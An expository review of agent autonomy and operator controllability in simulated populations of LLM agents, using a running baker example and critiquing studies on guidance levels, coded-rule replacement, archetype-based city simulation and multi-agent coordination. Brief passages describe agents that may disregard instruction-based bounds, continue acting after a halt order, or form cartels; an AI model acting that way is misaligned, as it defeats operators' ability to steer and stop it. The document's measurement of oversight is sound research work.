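# Agent autonomy as a design variable in simulated populations of AI agents

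## What autonomy and controllability mean for computational agents

In computer science, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents acting in one artificial environment, such as a market or a town, make up a simulated population, and each agent's actions change the situation the others face. Researchers run these populations to see what patterns emerge from many separate decisions. An agent's autonomy is the share of decisions it makes for itself, and the designer chooses how large that share is. The remaining decisions belong to the designer, other agents, or the operator who runs the simulation. Controllability is how far the operator can predict, steer and stop the population as a whole.

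"Autonomy" and "controllability" each have several meanings. Most people would reasonably expect controllability to fall as autonomy rises, but under some of these meanings that is true by definition, so no experiment could test it.

### Coded rules and language models

The older kind of simulated population is the agent-based model, in which collective patterns arise from many agents following individual decision rules. Suppose ten bakers sell the same loaf, which costs 2.00 coins to make. The cheapest baker starts at 3.00 and the other nine start higher. Every baker follows the same rule each morning. If anyone charged less than they did the day before, they set their price 0.05 below that day's lowest price, but never below 2.00. Otherwise they keep their price. On the first morning, nine bakers drop to 2.95. On the second, the tenth, now the most expensive, drops to 2.90. The lowest price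 falls by 0.05 a day, and by day 21 all ten bakers are selling at cost. This price war results from the bakers reacting to one another, though nothing in the rule describes one. If the designer changes the rule so that bakers match the lowest price instead of undercutting it, all ten charge 3.00 from the first morning on.

These bakers decide very little, because the designer made the pricing decision when writing the rule and the program only fills in yesterday's numbers. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe the extreme case, an agent that looks up every action in a table its designer filled in beforehand. They write that such an agent has no autonomy at all and would be lost if the environment changed in a way the designer had not foreseen. It is also impractical, since a table for chess alone would need about 35^100 entries.

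An LLM agent makes its choices with a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Developers usually add a memory and some tools, which are functions the model can call to act on its environment. An LLM baker would receive a written account of yesterday's sales and the prices across the street, and would answer with a new price or perhaps a letter to a rival. In 2023, Park and colleagues populated a simulation with such "generative agents". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reprints a description of them waking up, cooking breakfast, going to work, forming opinions and starting conversations.

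For the designer, the main difference is that nobody wrote down what the LLM baker does in each situation. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that the models behind today's agents are produced by generic learning algorithms and large amounts of data, with no pre-programmed rules for behaviour. Anyone can read the coded baker's rule and work out its next price by hand. To find out how an LLM baker answers a rival who proposes fixing prices, the designer has to run it, and more than once, because the same input can lead to different answers.

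The coded baker cannot answer that letter. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, call agents that run on condition-action rules "reactive" and note that a purely reactive agent can act only in situations that someone considered in advance. So a language model makes the baker more flexible, but also makes its behavior somewhat harder for the designer to foresee. It doesn't by itself give the baker much autonomy, because a designer can build a baker on the strongest model available and let it choose only between two prices.

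### Independent of whom?

Researchers have argued about the definition of autonomy for more than thirty years. In *Intelligent agents*, a survey that researchers still cite, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) listed it as one of four properties of an agent, along with communicating with other agents, responding promptly to changes and taking the initiative. They wrote that autonomous agents "operate without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have some control over their own actions and internal state. An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. If a rival can overwrite a baker's price list at will, the baker lacks control of its own state, even in a week when the rival leaves the list alone.

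In what Russell and Norvig call a stronger sense of the word, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge its designer built in, determines its behaviour. Their example is a clock whose maker somehow knows that the owner will fly to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism that moves the hands by six hours at the right moment. The clock shows the correct time without anyone intervening, but the intelligence seems to belong to the maker. They also describe the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Both the clock and the beetle do well on the first half of Wooldridge and Jennings's definition but badly on Russell and Norvig's.

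LLM agents fit this second definition awkwardly. The simulation's designer didn't write the knowledge that a language model absorbed in training, but the agent didn't gain it from its own experience in the simulation either. An LLM baker that ignores its sales records and prices bread by what it has read about bakeries may run for weeks without intervention and still have little autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense. The only way to find out whether the baker relies on its own experience is to change the environment and see whether its behaviour changes too.

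A third account comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi, whom Wooldridge and Jennings credit for their definition. His *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) claims that autonomy is a relation, in which an agent is autonomous *from* something. An agent can be autonomous from its environment, so that stimuli do not simply trigger its behaviour, and it can be autonomous from other agents. He divides this second kind, social autonomy, into executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent carries out a task, and motivational autonomy, which concerns its goals. He proposes a "double filter" to protect both beliefs and goals from influence. *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures* (Huber, 1999) summarises the filter as follows. The agent reasons about outside information before accepting it, and outside influences can change the agent's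 goals only through its beliefs.

Some definitions leave out independence from other agents, which Castelfranchi's includes. The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* defines an autonomous agent as one that acts in the world without human intervention, and a semi-autonomous agent as one with a human in the loop. This is probably enough for a single robot in a warehouse, but not for a population. Suppose a hundred LLM bakers run without any human involvement, and ninety-nine of them copy whatever price the hundredth sets. All of them are autonomous by the human-intervention test. By Castelfranchi's test, and by Wooldridge and Jennings's, which adds "or others", the ninety-nine are not autonomous in setting prices, because one baker decides for them all.

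Researchers also disagree about whether an agent can be autonomous if somebody else supplied all of its goals. Huber reports two definitions from the 1990s that allow this, one by Covrigaru and Lindsay and one by Luck and d'Inverno, and finds it "completely antithetical to the idea of autonomy". He proposes counting the layers of reasoning and representation between an outside influence and the inside of the agent, along the shortest path. A score of zero means that outsiders can write directly into the agent, and an infinite score means that no outside influence gets in, which Huber suspects would make the agent a sociopath. The count is crude, because ten layers that let everything through protect an agent no better than none. Huber's separate scores for beliefs, goals, intentions and the agent's stock of plans are useful because they can describe an agent whose beliefs are easy for outsiders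 to change but whose goals are not.

The field has not converged since. Lassiter and Bent, writing in September 2026, find no standard definition even of "agent", and they set OpenAI's definition beside Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents as systems that do tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic defines them as language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's definition concerns whether the system works without the user and Anthropic's concerns who picks the procedure, so a system could easily meet one without the other.

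### Autonomy as something the designer sets

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They argue that a developer can choose this extent without changing the agent's capability, meaning how well it performs, or its environment. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and even a mediocre agent has high autonomy if it handles a narrow, simple task unsupervised.

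To show this, they keep the agent's model, tools and request the same and change only the user's role. The request is roughly to research the use of generative AI in the United States and write a report.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and does most of it. The agent might suggest search terms, summarise a document or complete a line of code, but it does only what the user has requested or approved. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan that the user can edit directly, they divide the tasks between them, and the user can take over any of the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent leads the work and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may not be able to edit the results or take control directly.

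At level 4 the user is an *approver*. The agent displays its plan for information only, and consults the user when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a password, or needs approval for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Their exceptions include closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

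The separation of autonomy from capability is persuasive as a point about design, but it is harder to maintain in the measurement that Feng and colleagues propose. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user, and assign level 5 if it passes. If it fails, they let a user give approvals, then advice, then more, until the agent reaches the pass mark, and the amount of help determines the level. But a stronger model needs less help, so upgrading the model could raise an agent's level even if its developer changed nothing about when it must ask. For a simulation, it is simpler to read the level from the configuration, since the designer wrote it.

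Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a similar scale, adapted from the car industry's levels for self-driving vehicles. It runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or sometimes the system directing it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. The levels between depend on how many tasks the system handles alone and how closely the principal must attend. At A.2 the principal must be ready to take control at any moment; at A.3 the system does most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical ones; at A.4 it does everything by itself as long as certain conditions hold. Feng and colleagues give developers more help with designing the interaction, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel more carefully separate autonomy from other properties. They score it separately from the complexity of an agent's goals, its generality, and its efficacy, which is its power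 to change an environment, weighted by how much that environment matters. An agent with near-total control of a simulated world gets the same efficacy score as one with slight powers in the physical world, which helps explain why raising autonomy is less risky in a simulation.

Both scales describe one agent and the party it answers to. Feng and colleagues note that the user can be another agent, so a chatbot that consults a medical agent is a user as well as having one. They argue that a system made entirely of level 1 agents stalls, because every agent waits for someone to assign it a task. A system made entirely of level 5 agents may communicate so little that people find it hard to steer, debug and audit. They suggest that mixtures, or many level 2 agents, should work better. This is plausible, but they argue it from the definitions and report no experiment.

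A good deal of what happens in a population falls outside such a pair. Most of the agents that affect a baker are neither its user nor its servant; they are rivals, customers and acquaintances, and no level on either scale records how far the baker goes along with them. The rule for asking permission also looks at one action at a time. A level 4 baker stops for approval before a consequential step, and a price cut of 0.05 is nobody's idea of a consequential step. Ten bakers can ruin one another in three weeks without a single request reaching the operator. (If the rule did catch every small cut, the operator would face a pile of requests that grows with the population, which is a difficulty of its own.)

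Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that higher levels of autonomy "can only be achieved via a reduction" in external direction or oversight. This is true by definition, because they define a higher level of autonomy as less oversight. Testing whether autonomy reduces the operator's control therefore requires describing the agents' freedom in one set of terms and measuring control in another.

### Four settings

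An agent's autonomy can be divided into four things that a designer sets: who chooses the agent's goals, who chooses its procedure, which actions it may take, and when it must defer a decision to somebody else. The first two follow Castelfranchi's distinction between motivational and executive autonomy, and the five user roles mostly describe deferral. Feng and colleagues would put permitted actions under "agency" instead. In their example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has low agency and high autonomy. The distinction is sound, but any account of who decides what should still include the range of an agent's actions, because a baker that can only change a price in small steps leaves most of the town's future to the designer.

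Here is one simulated shopkeeper, an LLM baker, at both ends of each setting.

| Setting | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The designer orders the baker to make as much profit as it can each week. | The baker settles what to aim at: profit, loyal customers, a seat on the town council. |
| Procedure | The baker goes through fixed steps each morning: count the stock, read yesterday's sales, apply a formula. | The baker chooses what to look into, whom to consult and how to arrive at a price. |
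| Permitted actions | The baker can set the price of a loaf, between 2.00 and 4.00. | The baker can set any price, write to rivals, sign contracts, borrow money and buy other shops. |
| Deferral | The baker asks the operator before every price change. | The baker never asks anyone. |

A designer can change any row of the table without changing the other three. For example, a baker that is free to choose its goals but tightly restricted in its actions may decide to drive the shop next door out of business, but the most harmful thing it can do to that end is charge 2.00. Another baker, whose goal is fixed as profit but who can take every action in the table's last column, can propose a cartel to the whole street. A single autonomy score would hide this difference. According to Chai and Railton, current AI agents mostly resemble the second baker with respect to goals, since people specify the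 end and the system chooses sub-goals and plans.

With two values for each of the four settings, there are 16 possible bakers. A researcher who lets the bakers sign contracts and drops the approval step in the same week cannot tell which change moved the price of bread. The settings can also interact, even though a designer can adjust them separately. If the only permitted price is 3.00, for example, freedom of procedure has no effect on the price. A setting's effect also depends on the model's capability. Given permission to buy other shops, a weak model may never try, while a stronger one may own every shop on the street by the end of the month.

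Two of the rows involve a further choice. The bounds on actions can be written into the baker's instructions, which it may disregard, or enforced by the simulator, which rejects a price of 4.50 whatever the baker decides. A baker can also defer to a person or to another agent. If every baker asks the head of the guild before changing a price, each baker has little autonomy even though no human supervises any of the agents.

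### Predicting, steering and stopping

On the operator's side, each part of controllability needs its own measurement.

*Predicting* means saying in advance what the population will do. The operator forecasts some collective quantity, such as the average price of bread on day 30, then runs the simulation many times and records how far each result is from the forecast. Suppose the forecast is 2.50. One population ends five runs at 2.40, 2.45, 2.50, 2.55 and 2.60, an average miss of 0.06. Another ends at 2.00, 2.00, 2.50, 3.00 and 3.00, an average miss of 0.40. Both average 2.50, so a report that gave only the mean would make them look equally predictable. Forecasts about individual agents need a separate score, because an operator may predict the town's average price accurately without knowing which baker will go bankrupt.

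*Steering* means moving the population towards a result that the operator has chosen. Measuring it requires comparing runs with and without an intervention. Suppose the price of bread settles at 3.00 without an intervention, and the operator wants 2.50. If the price settles at 2.80 with one, the operator has achieved 0.20 of the desired 0.50 reduction, or 40 per cent. This figure should be reported with the number of agents the operator had to contact, how long the change took, whether it lasted after the intervention ended, and what else changed. Side effects matter because an operator who reaches the target price by closing half the shops has not steered very well.

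The natural measures of *stopping* are the time between the order to halt and the last action by any agent, the number of actions in between, and whatever carries on afterwards, such as a signed contract or a message waiting in someone's inbox. Another measure is whether the operator can stop one agent and leave the rest in working order. Simulations make stopping look easier than it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe simulated environments as having controlled boundaries and, often, states that can be reset, and an operator who owns the computer can always pause the simulation. Pausing stops every agent but doesn't show how the agents respond to an order to halt. Testing that requires keeping the simulation running after the order and counting the actions the agents still take.

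A population can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. The ten coded bakers are perfectly predictable, because anyone who has read their rule knows on the first morning that bread will cost 2.00 on day 21. But an operator can steer them only by rewriting the rule. A letter asking them to hold the price at 2.50 would have no effect, because the rule doesn't take letters as input. Ten LLM bakers would be harder to predict, but some of them might read the letter and comply.

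## How much of each decision is left to the agent

A designer can give an LLM agent only a goal, supply part of a method, or write out every step. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these options using agents that faced the same tasks on the same networks for the same number of rounds. The agents differed only in how much of the procedure they had to work out for themselves.

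### From free reasoning to fixed code

One of the tasks is graph colouring. Suppose a bakery touches three other shops, which do not touch one another, and every shopkeeper must paint the shop front a different colour from the shops next door. Shopkeepers can talk only to their neighbours. If there are four colours of paint, the baker can always find an unused one, because three neighbours use at most three. With only three colours, the neighbours may choose red, green and blue, leaving none for the baker. Two of the neighbours could have solved the problem by sharing a colour, but they had no reason to.

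Rachmut and colleagues call the four-colour version local and the three-colour version global. In a larger network, the local version offers one colour more than the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. Even the local version can go wrong if all the agents move at once, because two red neighbours may both switch to green, clash again, and both switch back. Algorithms for this problem avoid such loops with a tie-breaking rule. Each agent proposes a colour, and if two neighbours clash, the rule determines which one commits to its proposal.

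The researchers showed agents different amounts of an algorithm of this sort. Free agents received only the task and the required form of the answer. Others also received the algorithm's helper functions, which are small routines for jobs such as proposing a colour, either in plain language or in pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). These agents had to work out when to use each function. "Main pseudocode" agents received the overall sequence of steps without instructions for carrying them out. "Full pseudocode" agents received everything, including the tie-breaking rule. At the far end of the scale, a Python program ran the algorithm with no language model involved.

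The researchers generated 15 networks of 16 agents each: five with tight clusters and a few shortcuts, five with a handful of well-connected hubs, and five laid out like a map, with links between nearby agents. The agents exchanged messages for long enough that information from any one of them could reach all the others. They ran on three models in turn: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Besides colouring, the agents attempted matching, in which they pair off with neighbours until no further pair can form, and vertex cover, in which some agents take responsibility for all their links so that no link is left uncovered.

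The score for local colouring is the average of ln(1 + c²), where c is the number of links whose two ends have the same colour. A score of zero means that no links clashed. Matching and vertex cover use the same formula with their own counts of mistakes. The scores here are averages for Gemini, the strongest of the three models, on the local tasks.

| Agent | What the designer supplies | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
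|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | The task only | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| Function description | Helper functions in plain language | 0.55 | 0.78 | 2.21 |
| Function pseudocode | Helper functions in pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.03 |
| Main pseudocode | The sequence of steps | 1.05 | 1.85 | 2.34 |
| Full pseudocode | The whole algorithm | 0.76 | 2.61 | 3.48 |
| Code | A program that makes every choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

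Because the scores are logarithms of squared errors, their ratios are misleading. If every network had the same number of clashes, a colouring score of 1.99 would mean about 2.5 clashes, 0.34 about 0.6, and 0.76 about 1.1. Free agents would then have clashed roughly four times as often as the best guided ones, although the ratio of their scores is about six. In matching, the same conversion gives 1.3 mistakes for free agents, 1.1 for the best guided ones and 3.5 for agents with full pseudocode.

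Rachmut and colleagues conclude that intermediate levels of autonomy bring the strongest gains, and their Gemini results offer some support. In eight of the nine combinations of task and algorithm they report, counting the global versions, one of the two function-based agents had the lowest error of the five LLM types. If the type made no difference, a function-based agent would have come first by chance in three or four.

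But the intermediate agents behaved very differently from one another. In matching, where lower scores are better, agents that received only the main sequence of steps scored 1.85, worse than the free agents' 1.03. The best intermediate score was 0.78, but the standard errors of this score and the free score are both above 0.3, so the 0.25 improvement could easily be chance. The improvement in colouring is much too large to be chance. The intermediate agents are also hard to rank on a single scale from free to fixed, because an agent with the functions and no plan makes different decisions for itself than one with a plan and no functions.

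The code results are a bigger problem for the claim. Full pseudocode and the Python program contain the same algorithm, and the program solved every local problem. If taking decisions away from agents were harmful in itself, the program should have done worst of all. Matching probably went wrong because Gemini had trouble carrying out a long list of instructions, which is a limit on its capability. A model that followed pseudocode perfectly would do as well as the program, and the middle of the scale would lose its advantage, at least on tasks like these.

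The effect of guidance also varied by model. Every form of guidance helped the Llama agents about equally on the local tasks, while the Qwen agents hardly responded to guidance at all. Both models are small, and Google has since replaced the generation that Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to. These results are therefore weak grounds for advising the designer of a 2026 simulation to stop at function pseudocode.

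On the global tasks, results also depended on the choice of algorithm. With guidance from the simple local algorithm, Gemini's function-based agents again did best, though the program no longer reached a perfect score, because the algorithm guarantees only a workable solution and these tasks demand an optimal one. The researchers then tried guidance from distributed depth-first search, which goes through the agents in a fixed order and undoes earlier choices when it reaches a dead end. This method eventually finds the best answer, but 16 agents with three colours have 3^16, or about 43 million, possible colourings, so the program ran out of rounds and some of the Gemini agents did better. Guidance from this algorithm had inconsistent effects. Function descriptions gave the lowest error in maximum matching (1.02, against 1.24 for free agents) and the highest in minimum vertex cover (4.23,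 against 2.90), where full pseudocode did best at 1.54.

Guidance also changed how much the scores varied, and so how easy they were to predict. In local colouring, the standard error fell from 0.43 with free agents to 0.12 with function pseudocode, so a forecast of the final score would usually have been closer for the guided agents. In matching, it rose from 0.34 with free agents to 0.49 with full pseudocode. More detailed instructions evidently do not always make a population more predictable. (These figures combine differences between networks with differences between runs, and only the latter would surprise an operator who already knew the network.)

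All of these tasks suit a program very well, because the designer can state the goal exactly and an algorithm for it already exists. Rachmut and colleagues point out that such algorithms are fragile when somebody describes the problem vaguely or incompletely, and they expect language models to be useful in those cases. Their experiment includes no vague problems, but a fair test of the LLM agent's extra freedom would include some, such as a shopkeeper's request for "something warm, but not like the butcher's".

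### Replacing coded rules in classic models

Most simulated populations have no right answer to find, so researchers want to know whether the collective pattern still appears when language models take over the decisions. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten classic agent-based models of traffic, flocking, crowd evacuation, wealth, market competition, cooperation, segregation, civil violence, rumours and opinions.

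Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows how a language model can replace a fixed rule. Residents of two groups live on a grid. In one version, a resident with eight neighbours stays if at least three belong to the resident's own group and moves otherwise. The groups segregate even though no resident requires a majority. In the LLM version, a language model receives the same facts about a resident's neighbourhood and answers "move" or "stay". The language model now makes the decision, but the action space (the set of actions an agent can take) remains the same.

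The researchers scored each run by how closely its outcomes matched the average of ten runs of the coded version. For example, if the coded runs of a traffic model average a speed of 2.0 and a flow of 0.50, a run that ends with 1.8 and 0.55 is off by 10 per cent on each outcome and scores 0.90. When the deviations differ, the formula takes the root of their mean square, so large misses count for more. The coded rules themselves score below 1 because most of the models involve chance. Averaged over the ten models, runs of the coded rules scored 0.911, GPT-4o 0.898, DeepSeek-V3 0.900 and Qwen3-235B 0.885.

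By this measure, runs with language models came almost as close to the coded rules' average as the coded rules' own runs did. Segregation was the most stable pattern, and all three language models came within a few hundredths of the coded rule. Rumours still spread to a peak and then ran out of people who had not heard them. In a simulation where agents listen only to opinions fairly close to their own, the population still settled into three clusters under the setting that produces three in the coded version.

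Two models came out noticeably worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, in which fixed strategies for cooperating or cheating meet in pairs, coded runs are nearly identical to one another, so the score counts every slip by a language model in full. Slips can also multiply. A strategy that copies its opponent's last move can turn one accidental betrayal into a long exchange of retaliation. In flocking, each agent must choose an exact heading, and small errors in direction show up immediately in how tightly the flock holds together. Crowd evacuation also involves continuous movement, however, and there the language models stayed close to the coded version. (The opinion model had the lowest scores of all, but this was true of the coded rules too, because the number of final clusters can jump after a tiny change.)

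The results support using LLM agents in place of simple rules, but less strongly than they seem to. An agent that receives the same number as the rule, and can only move or stay, has little room to do anything surprising. The models' training text almost certainly includes descriptions of Schelling's model, so they may be reproducing a familiar result. The scores also compare summaries of whole populations, and two towns can be equally segregated even if different residents moved, for different reasons.

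Zhang and colleagues also tested a looser version of the setup on a grid of 400 residents, giving the language model a description of the neighbourhood in ordinary words and personal considerations such as the cost of moving and the resident's patience. Residents who saw only the rule's number were all satisfied by step 12, as in the coded version. With the richer description, residents put off moving, so they reached the same segregated endpoint at step 18. A forecast based on the coded model would have been right about the final pattern but wrong about the state of the town at step 12, which matters to someone planning an intervention because they need to know the timing as well as the endpoint.

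A designer can give some agents more freedom than others. In a second case, Zhang and colleagues draw on an earlier study by Mou and colleagues, who simulated how opinion on Twitter changed during three American controversies: MeToo, the abortion ruling in *Roe v. Wade* and Black Lives Matter. Each simulation had 1,000 users. A language model wrote the posts of the 300 most influential and active users, while the 700 ordinary users followed one of five coded rules for changing their attitude. The ordinary users responded to the stance of the influential users' posts but did not influence them.

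Adding the LLM users brought the simulated course of opinion closer to the real one for every rule and every controversy. The best mixed populations reached correlations with the real course of 0.724 for MeToo, 0.758 for *Roe* and 0.605 for Black Lives Matter, against 0.483, 0.733 and 0.448 for the best populations of coded users only. The improvement was clearest where the coded rule alone got the direction of change wrong, as two of the five rules did in *Roe*. The rule chosen for the ordinary users still mattered. Another mixed population in *Roe* reached only 0.427, well below the 0.733 of the best coded one.

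The LLM users were also probably less lifelike than one figure suggests. They took the same stance as the real people they stood for in 90 to 97 per cent of cases, but their F1 score, which penalises a program for missing the rarer answers, was only 0.34 to 0.37. If the score gives equal weight to support, neutrality and opposition, a program that always guessed the most common stance would score about the same. The simulated population can still follow the real trend, but its individual members may not reliably show which real people disagree.

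### The cost of individual decisions

Mixed populations are attractive partly because language models are expensive to run. A coded rule takes a computer almost no time, but an LLM agent has to query the model at least once for each decision, so a town of a thousand people making one decision a day needs at least a thousand queries a day. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wanted to simulate all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each week the residents had to decide whether to isolate at home and whether to go to work. There were too many residents to query a language model for each one.

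The simulation groups residents into archetypes, which are combinations of the characteristics that appear in the prompt, such as age, gender, income and neighbourhood. Suppose 50,000 residents share an archetype. The simulation asks the model three times whether a person with those characteristics will go to work, given the current number of infections and any stimulus payment. If the answers are yes, yes and no, the simulation sets the probability of working at two thirds and draws at random for each of the 50,000, so about 33,300 go to work. In one test, a decision by the whole city took 400 queries, or one per 21,000 residents.

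The language model decides for each archetype as a group, and a random draw then determines what each resident does, so residents can act differently without making any real decision of their own. With 50,000 draws, the randomness almost cancels out, and the model's three answers practically fix how many people go to work. An operator who has seen the answers can therefore easily predict the group's behavior, but if one answer is a fluke, nearly 17,000 people act on it. Chopra and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, the model in their main experiments, did considerably better when they combined more answers per archetype, and suggest that this dilutes the model's biases.

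To find out whether individual decisions are worth the expense, the researchers compared three populations. Two had 8.4 million residents, who followed coded rules in the first and were grouped into archetypes in the second. The third had only 300 residents, and the researchers scaled up its results to the size of the city. The second and third populations used a language model and were limited to 300 queries each per step, which gave every resident in the third its own query. The researchers fitted all three to data from December 2020 to April 2021, then forecast infections for 16 weeks and unemployment for 80. The errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

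| Who decides | Residents simulated | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model answer or a few per archetype | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| A coded rule | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| The model, separately for each resident | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The population with the most individual freedom did worst on both forecasts. This is a fair comparison of three ways to spend a fixed budget, but it is weak evidence on whether individual decisions improve a simulation, because the third population also differs from the others in size. Each of its 300 residents stands for 28,000 New Yorkers, and an epidemic among 300 people can die out or grow rapidly by chance, however decisions are made. Separating the effect of individual decisions from that of size would require running the same small population both ways, for example with 300 residents queried individually and then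 grouped into archetypes.

Cheaper models would allow larger populations of individually queried agents on the same budget, but the cost would still grow with the number of residents, whereas the cost of archetypes grows with the number of distinct descriptions. Archetypes stop saving money if the designer wants agents with personal histories. Two bakers of the same age and income no longer fit one archetype if a supplier cheated one of them last week, and after a few weeks of individual memories every resident would need their own. Chopra and colleagues therefore recommend archetypes for large populations whose members differ mainly in demographics, and consider individual LLM agents viable for small populations and highly personalised interventions.

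### Who decides within a group

In an archetype, many agents share a decision that none of them made. Agents working together on one task can divide decisions in other ways, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared four. In an *independent* group, three agents each work alone and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them. A *centralised* group has an extra agent, the orchestrator, that hands out subtasks to the other three, checks their results and decides what to do next. In a *decentralised* group there is no boss, and three agents debate for three rounds until they agree. A *hybrid* group has an orchestrator but also lets the workers talk to one another. (Who supervises from outside, and in particular whether a person does, is a separate matter.)

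They compared these groups with a single agent on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations of task set, model and structure. They kept the tools and prompts the same throughout and matched the total amount of reasoning, so a group of three shared roughly the allowance that a single agent had to itself. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with two of the group structures. For example, centralised groups succeeded on the planning tasks 28.2 per cent of the time, about half the single agent's 56.8 per cent.

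| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding facts across websites (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work such as email and calendars (Workbench) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
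| Making objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Central coordination lowered the success rate on four of the six task sets, though only the planning result leaves little doubt. The losses on office work and software repair were less than two percentage points. The command-line loss was larger, but Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks for it, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way for any one model and structure. For planning they used 100 tasks and nine models, and every kind of group did much worse than a single agent. The success rate was 41.5 per cent lower for decentralised groups and 39.1 per cent lower for hybrid groups.

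In the transcripts, a single agent making a diorite wall in Minecraft looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into place and crafts the wall. A centralised group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe took an instant to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three had nothing useful to do, and the group used up its allowance on messages. Financial analysis, by contrast, can be divided into useful separate tasks. One agent can read the company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator then combines what they found.

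The value of a central decision-maker depends on whether the task has separable parts and on someone noticing whether it does. An orchestrator that could give a whole task to one worker would presumably have avoided most of the planning losses.

### How much errors grow

Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised groups by 7.8, hybrid groups by 5.1 and centralised groups by 4.4. On a quick reading, these figures seem to mean that three agents working alone make 17 times as many mistakes as one, and that a central checker prevents most of them.

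A small model from *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows why this reading cannot be right. In it, n agents each handle one part of a job, and each makes an error with probability p. If errors are independent and one uncorrected error ruins the job, the group fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With three agents and a 10 per cent error rate, that is 27.1 per cent, or 2.7 times the single-agent rate. If a central checker catches 60 per cent of errors, each agent's chance of an uncorrected error falls to 4 per cent, and the group's failure rate falls to 11.5 per cent. In this model, the group's failure rate can never exceed n times the single-agent rate, so three agents cannot produce an amplification of 17.2.

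*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the figures 17.2 and 4.4 beside this model, but they measure a different quantity. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the text that agents produced while working, as an indication of how much extra work coordination failures caused. For finished tasks, they put the amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall success rates imply similarly small ratios. Independent groups failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.18, while the ratio for centralised groups was 1.01. In their statistical analysis, the larger figures had no significant effect on success after they controlled for other features of the groups.

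Checking by an orchestrator or by peers reduced certain mistakes. Agents in centralised groups contradicted themselves in 9.1 per cent of cases, against 16.8 per cent in independent groups, and overlooked something they had already established in 8.3 per cent, against 24.1 per cent. But checking requires messages, which leave less reasoning for the task. Centralised groups needed 27.7 turns on average, against 7.2 for a single agent, and had almost the same overall success rate (46.3 per cent against 46.6 per cent). Hybrid groups, in which agents communicated both with the orchestrator and with peers, needed 44.3 turns and had the most coordination failures.

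### When another decision-maker helps

Kim and colleagues are most confident in their finding that extra agents stop helping once a single agent already solves about 45 per cent of the tasks. This is plausible because a good agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to correct. On the two sets of tasks with the smallest samples, the threshold predicted correctly in about 15 of 16 cases. On the office tasks, however, single agents solved 62.9 per cent and decentralised groups still did 5.6 per cent better.

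The statistics behind the threshold are weaker than the description suggests. The regression term that tests it combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents. In the ordinary analysis, its p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) is 0.004. But the 260 combinations come from only six sets of tasks, and when the researchers account for this, the p-value rises to 0.105. The single agent's success rate by itself remains significant, but this shows mainly that groups tend to succeed on tasks that are also easy for one agent.

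Only some of the patterns held for newer models. On the website tasks, centralised or decentralised groups did best with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but the fitted equation had predicted hybrid groups for all three. With GPT-5.2, independent groups did 22.2 per cent worse than a single agent, but with Gemini 3.0 Pro they did 11.1 per cent better. Although the equation had correctly predicted the best structure in 87 per cent of held-out cases among the older models, a designer should probably rerun the comparison after changing models instead of relying on the equation.

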